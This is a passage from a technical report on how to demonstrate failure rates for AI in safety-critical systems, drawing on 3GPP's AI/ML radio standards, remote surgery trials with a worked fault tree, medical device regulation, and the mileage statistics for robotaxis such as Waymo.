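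Relying on monitoring makes the monitor itself safety-relevant, but Release 19 leaves much of the monitoring unspecified. In February 2026, RAN4 agreed not to set an accuracy metric for monitoring CSI prediction or a time limit for monitoring one form of AI positioning. Kumar (2026) points out in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* that the plans for Releases 19 and 20 include fallback but do not specify how quickly it must take effect.

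Kumar showed why the delay matters by testing 150 trained controllers in a simplified simulation where conditions changed just as each new controller took over. If the system kept the new controller, the total shortfall in service averaged 47.0 units. Returning to the old controller as soon as performance crossed a threshold reduced the average to 20.5, but with a delay of five time steps it was 46.3, almost as high as without switching back. Shifting control gradually between the two reduced it to 7.6 without delay and 35.0 with a five-step delay. The steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, so the simulation can't provide a time limit for real networks. Kumar also recommends that each device be able to fall back by itself, since it may need to do so because it has lost its connection.

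### When performance rises although the model no longer fits

Monitoring can also miss a change that calls for a different model. Huang and colleagues trained one model to compress CSI on small city cells with low antennas, and another on large cells with antennas above the rooftops. They then simulated a move from small cells to large ones. Switching to the second model raised the similarity score by about 10%. But the score could rise after the move even if the system kept the first model, because the channel in large cells is simpler. In that case, a monitor that raised an alarm only when performance fell would not have detected the change.

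The opposite mistake is also possible. If the signal weakens, predictions get worse even though the model still suits the environment, and replacing it would not help. A performance score depends on both how well the model fits and how hard the task is, and the monitor measures only their combined effect.

Suppose the duct marker moves from one hospital, where it shows a wrong outline once every 100 hours, to a second with easier cases, where it does so once every 150 hours. The second hospital might welcome the improvement, but it couldn't tell from the error rate that a version suited to its cameras might have shown a wrong outline only once every 500 hours.

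Huang and colleagues therefore suggest also checking whether the model's inputs still resemble its training data. For the duct marker, software could compare the colours, sharpness and case mix of new recordings with those of the training recordings. This check can detect a new camera, but not whether it makes the outlines less accurate.

Performance monitoring also uses up part of the capacity that the AI was supposed to save, because measuring the true channel requires extra reference signals from the base station. In split compression, the phone does not have the decoder and has no access to what the base station reconstructed.

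### What 3GPP has adopted

The table summarises the position, drawing mainly on Huang and colleagues.

| Release | Status | AI in the radio |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Study complete | CSI feedback, beam prediction and positioning |
| 19 | Main specifications completed in 2025; work on device tests continuing through 2026 | Beam prediction, CSI prediction and positioning |
| 20 | In progress, scheduled into 2027 | Split CSI compression for 5G; study of AI for 6G |
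| 21 | Planned | First 6G specifications |

Release 19 allows CSI prediction only with a model in the phone, according to 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*. RAN4's study of AI testing for 6G runs until the second quarter of 2027. 3GPP's ground rules require that a 6G network also be able to operate without AI.

Much was still undecided when RAN4 met in Dalian, China, in May 2026. 3GPP's *WF on [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) records agreement on the basic size of the encoder and how to build the shared dataset. The companies had not agreed whether base stations with 64 or more antenna ports need a separate model, or how much accuracy a single model may lose by serving many configurations. They also had not designed the performance requirement. MediaTek noted that one meeting remained for the Release 19 beam work. Olbrich's *6G in Dalian* describes RAN4's wider 6G study as being at an early stage,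 with the next meetings due in late August and mid-October.

### Average gains and rare failures

None of these AI criteria resembles URLLC's limit of 10⁻⁵. Suppose a phone's good predictions give 2.5 times the data rate of a random precoder, but a share f of its predictions are no better than random. Its overall ratio is then

γ = 2.5(1 − f) + f = 2.5 − 1.5f

and it reaches 2.2 as long as f is no more than 0.2. The phone could pass with one useless prediction in five, which is 20,000 times URLLC's failure limit.

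Companies have proposed similar measures for 6G beam prediction. In 3GPP's *Topic summary for [119][107-B] 6G AI (part II)* (2026), Nokia proposes judging predicted signal strength by the error that 90% of predictions stay within, and OPPO proposes a version based on the 5th and 95th percentiles. Neither measure limits the error in the remaining predictions. *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* (Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report by test equipment makers and Dell, allows for some inaccuracy in AI and treats better overall network performance as the main goal.

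That is a reasonable goal for a function that saves capacity, but it means that passing an AI test is weak evidence that a modem is suitable for remote surgery, where there may be no time to resend a message. The separate 0.001% device test counts decoding errors rather than bad predictions. A hospital could ask its operator to switch the AI functions off for the robot's connection, or measure the live link with them on.

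### How much of this suits a surgical AI

Radio engineers can monitor first because, if CSI prediction goes wrong, the phone returns to ordinary reports and the user loses only some speed. The network can also measure the true channel almost immediately and compare it with the prediction. Surgical AI often lacks both advantages, since stopping can itself cause injury and errors may come to light only days later. This is a sound objection to copying 3GPP's preference for monitoring over retesting. Even for a duct marker that can switch itself off, monitoring would detect a bad update only after surgeons had seen its wrong outlines.

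The objection is weaker against 3GPP's findings about testing. Radio companies got scores that differed by up to half until they shared a dataset, even though their data are easy to generate and check. Surgical companies should expect at least as much trouble getting comparable scores.

For surgery, retesting before rollout deserves priority, and the stored inputs that RAN4 set aside could make it practical. Testing against a limit of one wrong outline in 500 hours takes 1,500 hours without a failure. Four updates a year, each tested on new patients, would therefore require 2,000 three-hour operations annually. A computer replaying stored recordings at ten times normal speed could test an update in about six days, using reference outlines that already exist. Medical regulators can also approve a plan for such changes in advance.

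Replay is less reliable when developers know which recordings defeated the last version, because they can train the next one to pass them. The usual confidence calculation then no longer holds. An independent assessor should therefore keep the recordings secret and regularly replace some with recordings of recent operations. Recordings are adequate for checking an outline, but not for testing an AI that moves the instrument, because each movement changes what the camera would have seen next. The manufacturer of such a robot would also need a simulator or supervised trials. Apple's shadow mode could then show how a new version behaves on current patients before any surgeon relies on it, though not whether surgeons would notice its mistakes.

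## Applying the method to remote surgery

In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, but the first randomised trial of remote surgery appeared only in January 2026. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or kidney tumours (*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*). Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in remote surgery.

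The trial counted an operation as successful only if it followed the planned steps without obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, a switch to another method, or a postponement caused by the equipment. All 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones met this definition. The team postponed the other local operation for three days because a piece of equipment had crushed a cable before the patient was under anaesthetic.

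Wang and colleagues concluded that remote surgery was not inferior, meaning that its probability of success was at most ten percentage points lower. That margin is 10,000 times URLLC's failure limit. With no failures in 32 operations, an assessor can rule out only failure rates above 8.9%, at 95% confidence. The conditions were also favourable, since every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, engineers checked the lines beforehand, and the trial excluded patients with a body mass index above 30. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which method they had used.

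### Networks and delays in practice

The trial provides almost no evidence about 5G. Dedicated fixed lines carried the commands and the video over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km, and 5G carried only the conference call between the two teams. The average round-trip network delay was 20 to 48 ms, depending on the route. Each route lost an average of 0 to 1.5 video frames per operation. Assuming the video ran at 30 frames a second, the worst route lost about five frames per million.

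An earlier trial, reported in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did connect hospitals by 5G, along with a dedicated line and commercial broadband, and switched between them automatically. All 18 operations succeeded and no frames were lost. The two trials are not fully independent evidence, because they overlap in hospitals, researchers and robot, and both teams included staff of the robot's manufacturer, Edge Medical.

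Most other evidence comes from reports of one or a few patients. In *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, Aksakal, Soputro and colleagues (2026) found only six such studies up to June 2025, covering seven patients. The table compares three of those cases with the two trials.

| Remote operations | Patients | Distance | Main connection | Round-trip network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | Dedicated fixed lines | 20–48 ms on average |
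| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450–2,200 km | Dedicated line, broadband and 5G | 17–53 ms on average |
| Gansu, China | 1 | 52 km | Wireless 5G | 140 ms on average, 464 ms at most |
| Shanghai to Kuwait City | 1 | 6,935 km | Fibre, with 5G as backup | 181 ms on average, 304 ms at most |
| Cleveland and Abu Dhabi | 1 | 11,412 km | Managed wide-area network | 115 ms on average |

The 52 km operation over wireless 5G had a longer peak delay than the one between Shanghai and Kuwait. Light makes a 104 km round trip through fibre in about half a millisecond, so nearly all of that delay must have come from the radio link, queues and equipment. The 115 ms figure for Cleveland may describe one direction only, because light would need 114 ms for the round trip along the shortest possible route, and real cables are longer.

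Published delays are hard to compare. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists two series that used the same model of robot over 5G at average distances of just under 200 km. One reports a total delay of 31.5 ms and the other 176 ms, probably because the first figure covers only the network and the second also includes the camera, the screen and the robot.

American trials are at an earlier stage. The hospital group AdventHealth obtained an investigational device exemption from the FDA, which permits a trial of a device or use the agency has not yet authorised for sale. On 14 June 2025, one of its surgeons in Florida removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that the same study had completed nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda by October 2026.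 On 25 October, surgeon Vipul Patel performed the first remote operation between two American hospitals, with a qualified surgeon in the room with the patient.

### How much delay a surgeon can tolerate

With a round-trip delay of 48 ms, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 1 mm before the surgeon sees it move. At 181 ms it travels 3.6 mm, and at 464 ms, 9.3 mm. The camera and screen add to the network delay. On the longest route in Tai and colleagues' trial, the network took 53 ms, and coding and displaying the video took about 20 ms each. If those delays add up, the surgeon saw the scene about 93 ms late, not counting the robot's response time.

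Aksakal and colleagues cite 200 ms as the delay below which surgeons generally keep functional control. In early experiments on pigs, delays approaching 900 ms made the instruments lag visibly and degraded the surgeon's view. Brief peaks above 200 ms did not interrupt the operations in Gansu or Kuwait, so Aksakal and colleagues suggest that the average delay may be a better measure than isolated peaks.

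Seven patients are too few to support that suggestion. A surgeon can slow down when the delay is a constant 180 ms, but has no warning of a sudden peak during a cut. A hospital should therefore record the longest delays and what the instruments were doing during them, as well as the average delay.

Software can also compensate for delay. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* describes a predictive computer model of the operation. One experienced urologist used it to remove patients' kidneys with a delay of 300 ms. The study had no control group and did not test longer delays on patients. A surgeon who works from a predicted scene depends on the prediction as well as the link, and gets no warning when a plausible prediction is wrong.

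### Requirements that disagree

The telecommunications industry has published several sets of requirements for remote surgery. TS 22.104, 3GPP's specification for networks that control machines, has one set for a robot and console in the same room and another for surgery over a wide area. *Remote Robotic Surgery*, published by the North American industry body ATIS, provides a third. The last column of the table shows the average interruption each availability figure allows in a two-hour operation.

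| Requirement | Service availability | One-way delay | Interruption in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP, same room | above 99.999999% | under 2 ms | 0.07 ms |
| 3GPP, wide area | above 99.9999% | under 20 ms | 7 ms |
| ATIS | above 99.9% | under 10 ms | 7 seconds |

The ATIS figure allows 1,000 times as much interruption as 3GPP's wide-area figure, but its delay limit of 10 ms is half as long. Light travels 2,000 km through fibre in that time, so no network could have met the limit on the 2,800 km route in Wang and colleagues' trial, yet the operations succeeded. ATIS also expects a data rate below 10 megabits per second in each direction, but the video in Tai and colleagues' trial used almost 13.

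ATIS sets a stricter requirement for packets than for the service. Its packet figure of "< 0.001%" is evidently a loss rate, equivalent to URLLC's 99.999% reliability. It also requires the application to survive more than 100 ms without a message. A link could meet both requirements and still drop out for seven seconds at a time. ATIS also limits missed detections and false alarms to 1% each, but does not state what the system must detect. These limits are listed with the sensing figures, so they probably do not apply to an AI that recognises anatomy.

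None of these documents derives its availability figure from the harm an interruption could do to a patient. The fault tree below makes that derivation possible.

### Evidence on surgical AI

The best-known result in autonomous surgery is from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of surgeons at work. One neural network chooses the next step and describes it in words, and another turns that description into movements. The robot completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal without human help on eight organs from dead pigs.

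Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Counting the 17 tasks in each procedure separately gives 136 successes and an upper limit of 2.2% per task, but this treats tasks on the same organ as independent, and a patient needs all 17 to succeed. The result is strong evidence that the robot can do the procedure. It is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail in a patient, partly because the organs did not bleed or move with breathing.

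Later research has mostly addressed narrower tasks. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) is about tracking a suture thread. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) presents the first systematic evaluation of general-purpose imitation learning for robots that assist surgeons in open surgery. It concludes that this assistance is feasible for suture following, where the robot manages the loose thread while the surgeon stitches.

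AI that assists a surgeon or physician is already on sale. The FDA has cleared software for Intuitive Surgical's Ion, a robot that guides a thin tube into the lungs to take tissue samples. According to MedTech Dive, the software uses AI to correct the planned route when a nodule has shifted since the scan. Intuitive planned a limited launch before a wider release in 2026, to learn how the software performs in different environments.

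Reports of harm provide some evidence, but not a failure rate. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, since its manufacturer added AI, compared with eight before. Many reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head, which would be a silent failure. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many operations used each version. Hospitals may also have reported more problems once they knew the system contained AI, and a report does not establish that the AI was at fault.

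### A fault tree for one operation

Suppose a surgeon takes two hours to remove a gallbladder remotely, while the duct marker outlines the common bile duct on the screen. A local surgeon stays in the operating theatre with a second console. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

The assessor first defines the event to prevent, which here is a serious injury caused by the link, the AI, the robot or a handover between surgeons. An injury is serious if the patient needs another operation, suffers lasting harm or dies. The limit is one such injury in 10,000 operations. Surgeons injure a bile duct in roughly one to five of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, so the technology would add at most a tenth to that risk. But surgeons performed over 3.1 million operations with Intuitive's da Vinci robots in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*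 (2026). At that scale, the limit would allow about 310 serious injuries a year.

A fault tree works backwards from the injury to the combinations of events that could cause it. The assessor multiplies the probabilities within each branch below, because every event in the branch has to happen, then adds up the results, because any one branch can cause the injury.

| Branch | Events that lead to injury | Assumed probabilities | Result per operation |
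|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The link is down for longer than the robot can safely wait; this happens at a dangerous moment; the local surgeon takes over too late | 0.004 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AI | The screen shows a wrong outline; a sharp instrument is close to the duct; neither surgeon notices | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Robot | An arm moves without a command; the protective stop fails | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
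| Staff | The surgeons hand over control; they make a dangerous mistake in doing so | 0.02 × 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁴ |

The AI gets half of the total because its failure rate is the hardest to reduce and to demonstrate. A manufacturer with a better model could give some of that share to the link, for example to operate over a less reliable network.

The link branch allows a serious interruption in one operation in 250. If interruptions last 30 seconds on average, the required availability is

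1 − (0.004 × 30 ÷ 7,200) ≈ 99.998%

which lies between the ATIS figure and 3GPP's wide-area figure. A link with 99.9% availability and 30-second interruptions would have one in about every four operations, 60 times the allowed rate. 3GPP's eight nines would be far more than this operation needs. Two lines could meet the limit even if each failed in one operation in 50, provided that no more than about a sixth of those failures affected both.

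### Where the branches interact

Some events can affect more than one branch of the tree, although the tree shows them as separate. A power cut could disable both the link and the robot. A failure in the operator's core network could cut off both the robot and the telephone call the remote surgeon would use to warn the local team. Sending the call over a different network from the commands, as in Wang and colleagues' trial, reduces this danger if the two networks do not share equipment.

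The link can also make a correct AI output wrong. Suppose software sends the video and the outline separately, and the outline arrives 100 ms after its frame. If the tissue is moving at 20 mm/s, the outline will be 2 mm out of place, which is the duct marker's entire tolerance. The AI drew the outline correctly and the network delivered it, so separate tests of the two would miss the error. The manufacturer could prevent it by drawing the outline on the frame before transmission, or by using time stamps to match each outline to its frame. A robot that uses the outline to restrict its own movements would need the AI at the patient's end, because an outline sent from another city would arrive too late. ATIS also specifies that AI for remote surgery should run on the premises.

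The two surgeons may also miss the same errors, since both look at the same picture. If they miss half of the dangerous wrong outlines instead of a tenth, the AI branch rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, two and a half times the limit for the whole operation. To stay within its share, the AI could then show a wrong outline in at most one operation in 500.

### What the local surgeon contributes

When the connection fails, the local surgeon has to finish the operation or make the patient safe. The takeover has several stages:

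1. The robot notices that messages have stopped and holds its instruments still.
2. An alarm tells the team, which confirms that the remote surgeon no longer has control.
3. The local surgeon, who may be at the bedside in sterile gloves, goes to the second console.
4. The console matches its hand controls to the current positions of the instruments, so that the arms do not jump.
5. The local surgeon checks the scene and continues.

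Tai and colleagues describe their takeover as immediate and seamless, and Wang and colleagues say that takeover "can be rapid", but neither trial reports a measured time. If we assume that the whole sequence takes 45 seconds and a damaged vessel bleeds at 200 ml a minute, the patient would lose 150 ml before the surgeon could act, compared with a median of 50 ml for an entire remote operation in Wang and colleagues' trial. The robot can detect a lost message within milliseconds, but that saves little time if the surgeon then needs most of a minute.

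The local surgeon also has to be able to do the operation. In the Shanghai-to-Kuwait operations described in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, the surgeons at both ends were fellowship-trained specialists in urological cancer. This is a sensible precaution in early trials, but the main argument for remote surgery is that many hospitals have no such specialist. The good results so far therefore come from operations with a safeguard that those hospitals may not have.

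In the fault tree, if no local doctor could take over and every serious interruption at a dangerous moment injured the patient, the link could fail in no more than one operation in 2,500, which would require an availability of about 99.9998%. A local doctor who could not remove a gallbladder but could stop bleeding and withdraw the instruments would lower that requirement. The manufacturer would have to measure how well such doctors perform.

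Regulators and surgeons have not settled these matters. The Society of Robotic Surgery's (2026) questions for a March 2026 panel with regulators included "fail-safe transition" and what evidence would show safety across a network.

### Evidence for each branch

Testing the whole operation against a limit of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 operations without a serious injury. The tree replaces this test with smaller ones, many of which need no patient. The numbers below assume independent trials with no failures and 95% confidence in each test.

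| Branch | Test of the component | Test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 750 two-hour periods of test traffic without a serious interruption | 30 unannounced drills in which the local surgeon takes over in time |
| AI | 300 recorded operations without a wrong outline | 30 simulated wrong outlines, all noticed by the surgeons |
| Robot | 3,000 operations or equivalent bench tests without an uncommanded movement | 300 deliberately created faults, all stopped in time |
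| Staff | Records showing how often handovers occur | 3,000 rehearsed handovers without a dangerous mistake |

The link test takes about nine weeks if test traffic runs over the lines that the operation will use day and night, including during network maintenance. The manufacturer can test the AI on recordings from several hospitals, but it has to retest the surgeons' vigilance under the delays of a remote operation, because surgeons coping with delayed video may have less attention left for the outline. The 30 drills and 30 wrong outlines should involve many surgeons, because one surgeon's results would be little evidence of how vigilant the others are.

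The assessor also has to estimate how often an instrument is close to the duct and how often an interruption would be dangerous. The assessor can get both figures from recordings if surgeons agree on which moments count as dangerous.

Passing every test at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence in the total. In seven of the eight tests, a component or safeguard that is worse than its limit has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 35%. To keep the combined chance below 5%, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each test, which takes about 65% more trials. This would still be far less work than 30,000 operations, but the saving depends on the tree being complete, because a hazard that nobody thought of, such as the late outline, has no branch and so is not tested.

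### Approval in the United States

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The agency did not issue its first formal guidance on surgical robots, which is still a draft, until September 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page document covers stability, delay, instrument control, software, wireless technology and clinical data. A delay or failure rate for the link would fit under those headings.

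However, the draft does not cover the operation in the fault tree. It excludes autonomous robots and any robot whose console is outside the patient's operating theatre, although some of its recommendations may still be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). The FDA discussed both kinds of robot at a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop's stated purpose was to learn from users and manufacturers how to weigh benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026), so binding numerical limits are unlikely to follow soon. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) lists both subjects among the agency's priorities for its 2027 financial year.

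Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answer on simulation matters for estimating a failure rate, because half of the tests in the table above depend on simulated events.

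In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI software, the FDA asks manufacturers to report performance with its statistical uncertainty, including results for different patient groups. The duct marker's manufacturer would report the rate of wrong outlines there, along with the definition of failure and the confidence limit. The rate would not by itself decide whether the marker passes. Many devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the FDA may compare the rate with an older product's rather than with a fixed limit.

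A failure rate could matter more when a product is updated. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, points out that regulators designed device classes for products with fixed functions. For products that will change, the FDA can review a predetermined change control plan together with the original product. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the duct marker, the plan could require each new version to pass a test on 300 recorded operations that an independent assessor has kept secret. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA made final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general a priority for its 2026 financial year.

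Medical devices that use generative AI may get separate rules. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) describes testing these devices on benchmarks, confirming the results clinically, and then monitoring the devices in proportion to their risk. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency sees different regulatory challenges in these devices than in traditional software. Software that fills in missing video frames during a remote operation might fall under these rules. Its failure rate on recordings would count as a benchmark result and would still have to be confirmed in live operations.

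### European law and the IEC standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires programmable devices to be reliable and perform as intended. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the regulation sets no numerical failure rate. The manufacturer would put the fault tree in its risk management file and the trial results in its clinical evaluation, and a notified body would examine both.

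The AI Act comes closer to requiring a published figure. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's approval. Manufacturers of high-risk AI must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. The duct marker's failure rate could appear there. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

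Most of the technical detail is in international standards. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires the manufacturer to identify the device's essential performance, the functions whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots. For remote surgery, the manufacturer might list stopping safely when the link fails as part of essential performance. The limits in the fault tree would then set how reliably the robot must stop safely.

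ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, separates the probability that a dangerous situation arises from the probability that it then causes harm. The fault tree has the same division. A wrong outline near a sharp instrument is the dangerous situation, and it leads to harm if the surgeons don't notice it. A measured failure rate for the AI would replace a guess used in estimating the first probability.

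The standard for medical software, IEC 62304, gives such a rate much less weight. It sorts software into three safety classes according to the injury that a failure could cause, with stricter development rules for the higher classes. The 2015 version requires the manufacturer to assume, when assigning the class, that the software will fail with a probability of 1. A certificate showing that the duct marker is wrong in only one operation in 10,000 therefore cannot lower the class, although safeguards outside the software can.

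## Applying the method to automated vehicles

An assessor of automated vehicles has far more data than an assessor of surgical AI. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, while the randomised trial of remote surgery covered 32 remote operations. A robotaxi makes most of its decisions on board, so it depends less on the network than a remote operation does.

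### Three kinds of dependence on the network

In ordinary traffic, an automated vehicle uses its own sensors and computers to recognise pedestrians, choose its path and brake. It can keep driving if the wireless connection drops, so URLLC's reliability has almost no effect on how often the vehicle crashes.

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control but sends a question to a person in an operations centre, for example about whether a lane is closed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" agents who do this work at Waymo. A delay of a few seconds usually only lengthens the trip, because the vehicle can wait. The useful measure of reliability is the share of questions that someone answers correctly within, say, ten seconds, which depends on staffing as much as on the radio link.

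In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance while watching live video. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car travels 1.4 m during a delay of 100 ms. If the commands stop and the car waits 0.3 seconds before braking at 4 m/s², it travels

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 28 m

with nobody steering. 3GPP's requirement for remote driving, at speeds of up to 250 km/h, is 99.999% reliability within 5 ms. Since people take about a second to react to a hazard, 5 ms is a tiny part of the total delay. A long interruption is more dangerous, and an average failure rate does not limit its length.

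| Dependence | What the network carries | Tolerable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that the vehicle needs at that moment | Not applicable | The vehicle drives on |
| Remote assistance | Occasional questions, images and answers | Seconds | The vehicle waits and may block traffic |
| Remote driving | Continuous video and commands | Roughly a tenth of a second, including the camera and screen | The vehicle must stop safely by itself |

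### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

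An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. About eight agents are busy on average, so a team of 20 copes easily. Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a question after every five minutes of driving. The team can answer only 40 questions a minute, so each car gets one answer every 25 minutes and spends 20 of those minutes waiting. The wait would be this long even if every message arrived within a millisecond.

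Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut the cars off from their agents. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so the case is better evidence about staffing than about wireless connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This makes the cars less dependent on agents but also removes some of the human checks.

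Other events have since stopped many cars at once. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

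When a power cut leaves many robotaxis stuck at once, these are common-cause failures, and a failure rate per vehicle doesn't show that they happened together. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during one such power cut, so an operator might have to free them in a particular order. A certificate for a fleet should therefore limit how many vehicles may be stuck at the same time, as well as how often any one of them gets stuck.

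### The 275-million-mile estimate

The best-known calculation of how much driving would demonstrate safety comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, began with the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and applied the failure-free formula, as an assessor would for surgical cases. At 95% confidence, the number of miles without a death is

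n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, 3.9 million miles would be enough.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than no worse, usually takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

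n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that a fleet with death rate λ passes. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles, and one that is 5% safer would need 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two manufacturers relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection applies to the figures in billions of miles but not to the figure of 275 million, which does not use that distribution. With exact probabilities, a fleet could rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers by driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have an 87% chance of doing so, so the largest mileages are needed only to demonstrate small improvements over human drivers.

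Driverless Future also objects that RAND divided deaths rather than fatal crashes by miles, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes instead lowers the rate for human drivers and raises the required mileage by about 9%, to roughly 300 million.

### What Waymo's miles establish

Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo's cars had driven 220 million by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 17 million a month and probably passed 275 million in early July.

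Waymo did not pass RAND's test, which allows no deaths, because in January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. RAND's figure for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, and an assessor who counted Waymo's the same way would require at least 435 million miles.

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

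| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 crashes | 183 crashes | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 crashes | 80 crashes | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 crashes | 3 crashes | 95% |

Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. Even for serious injuries, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over this distance, far below the human baseline of 58. If that baseline is roughly right, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

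The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles to compare them statistically. If one of the three serious crashes was fatal, the fleet's rate could be as high as 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. If all three were fatal, it could be as high as 2.9. Both limits are above RAND's rate for human drivers.

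Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this assumes that automated vehicles' crashes become fatal about as often as human drivers' do. A rare software error at high speed could make that assumption false. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results support the inference that deaths would fall, but they depend on the simulator and include only crashes that human drivers had.

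### Choosing the human baseline

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched human crashes to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's current baseline uses the same approach. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

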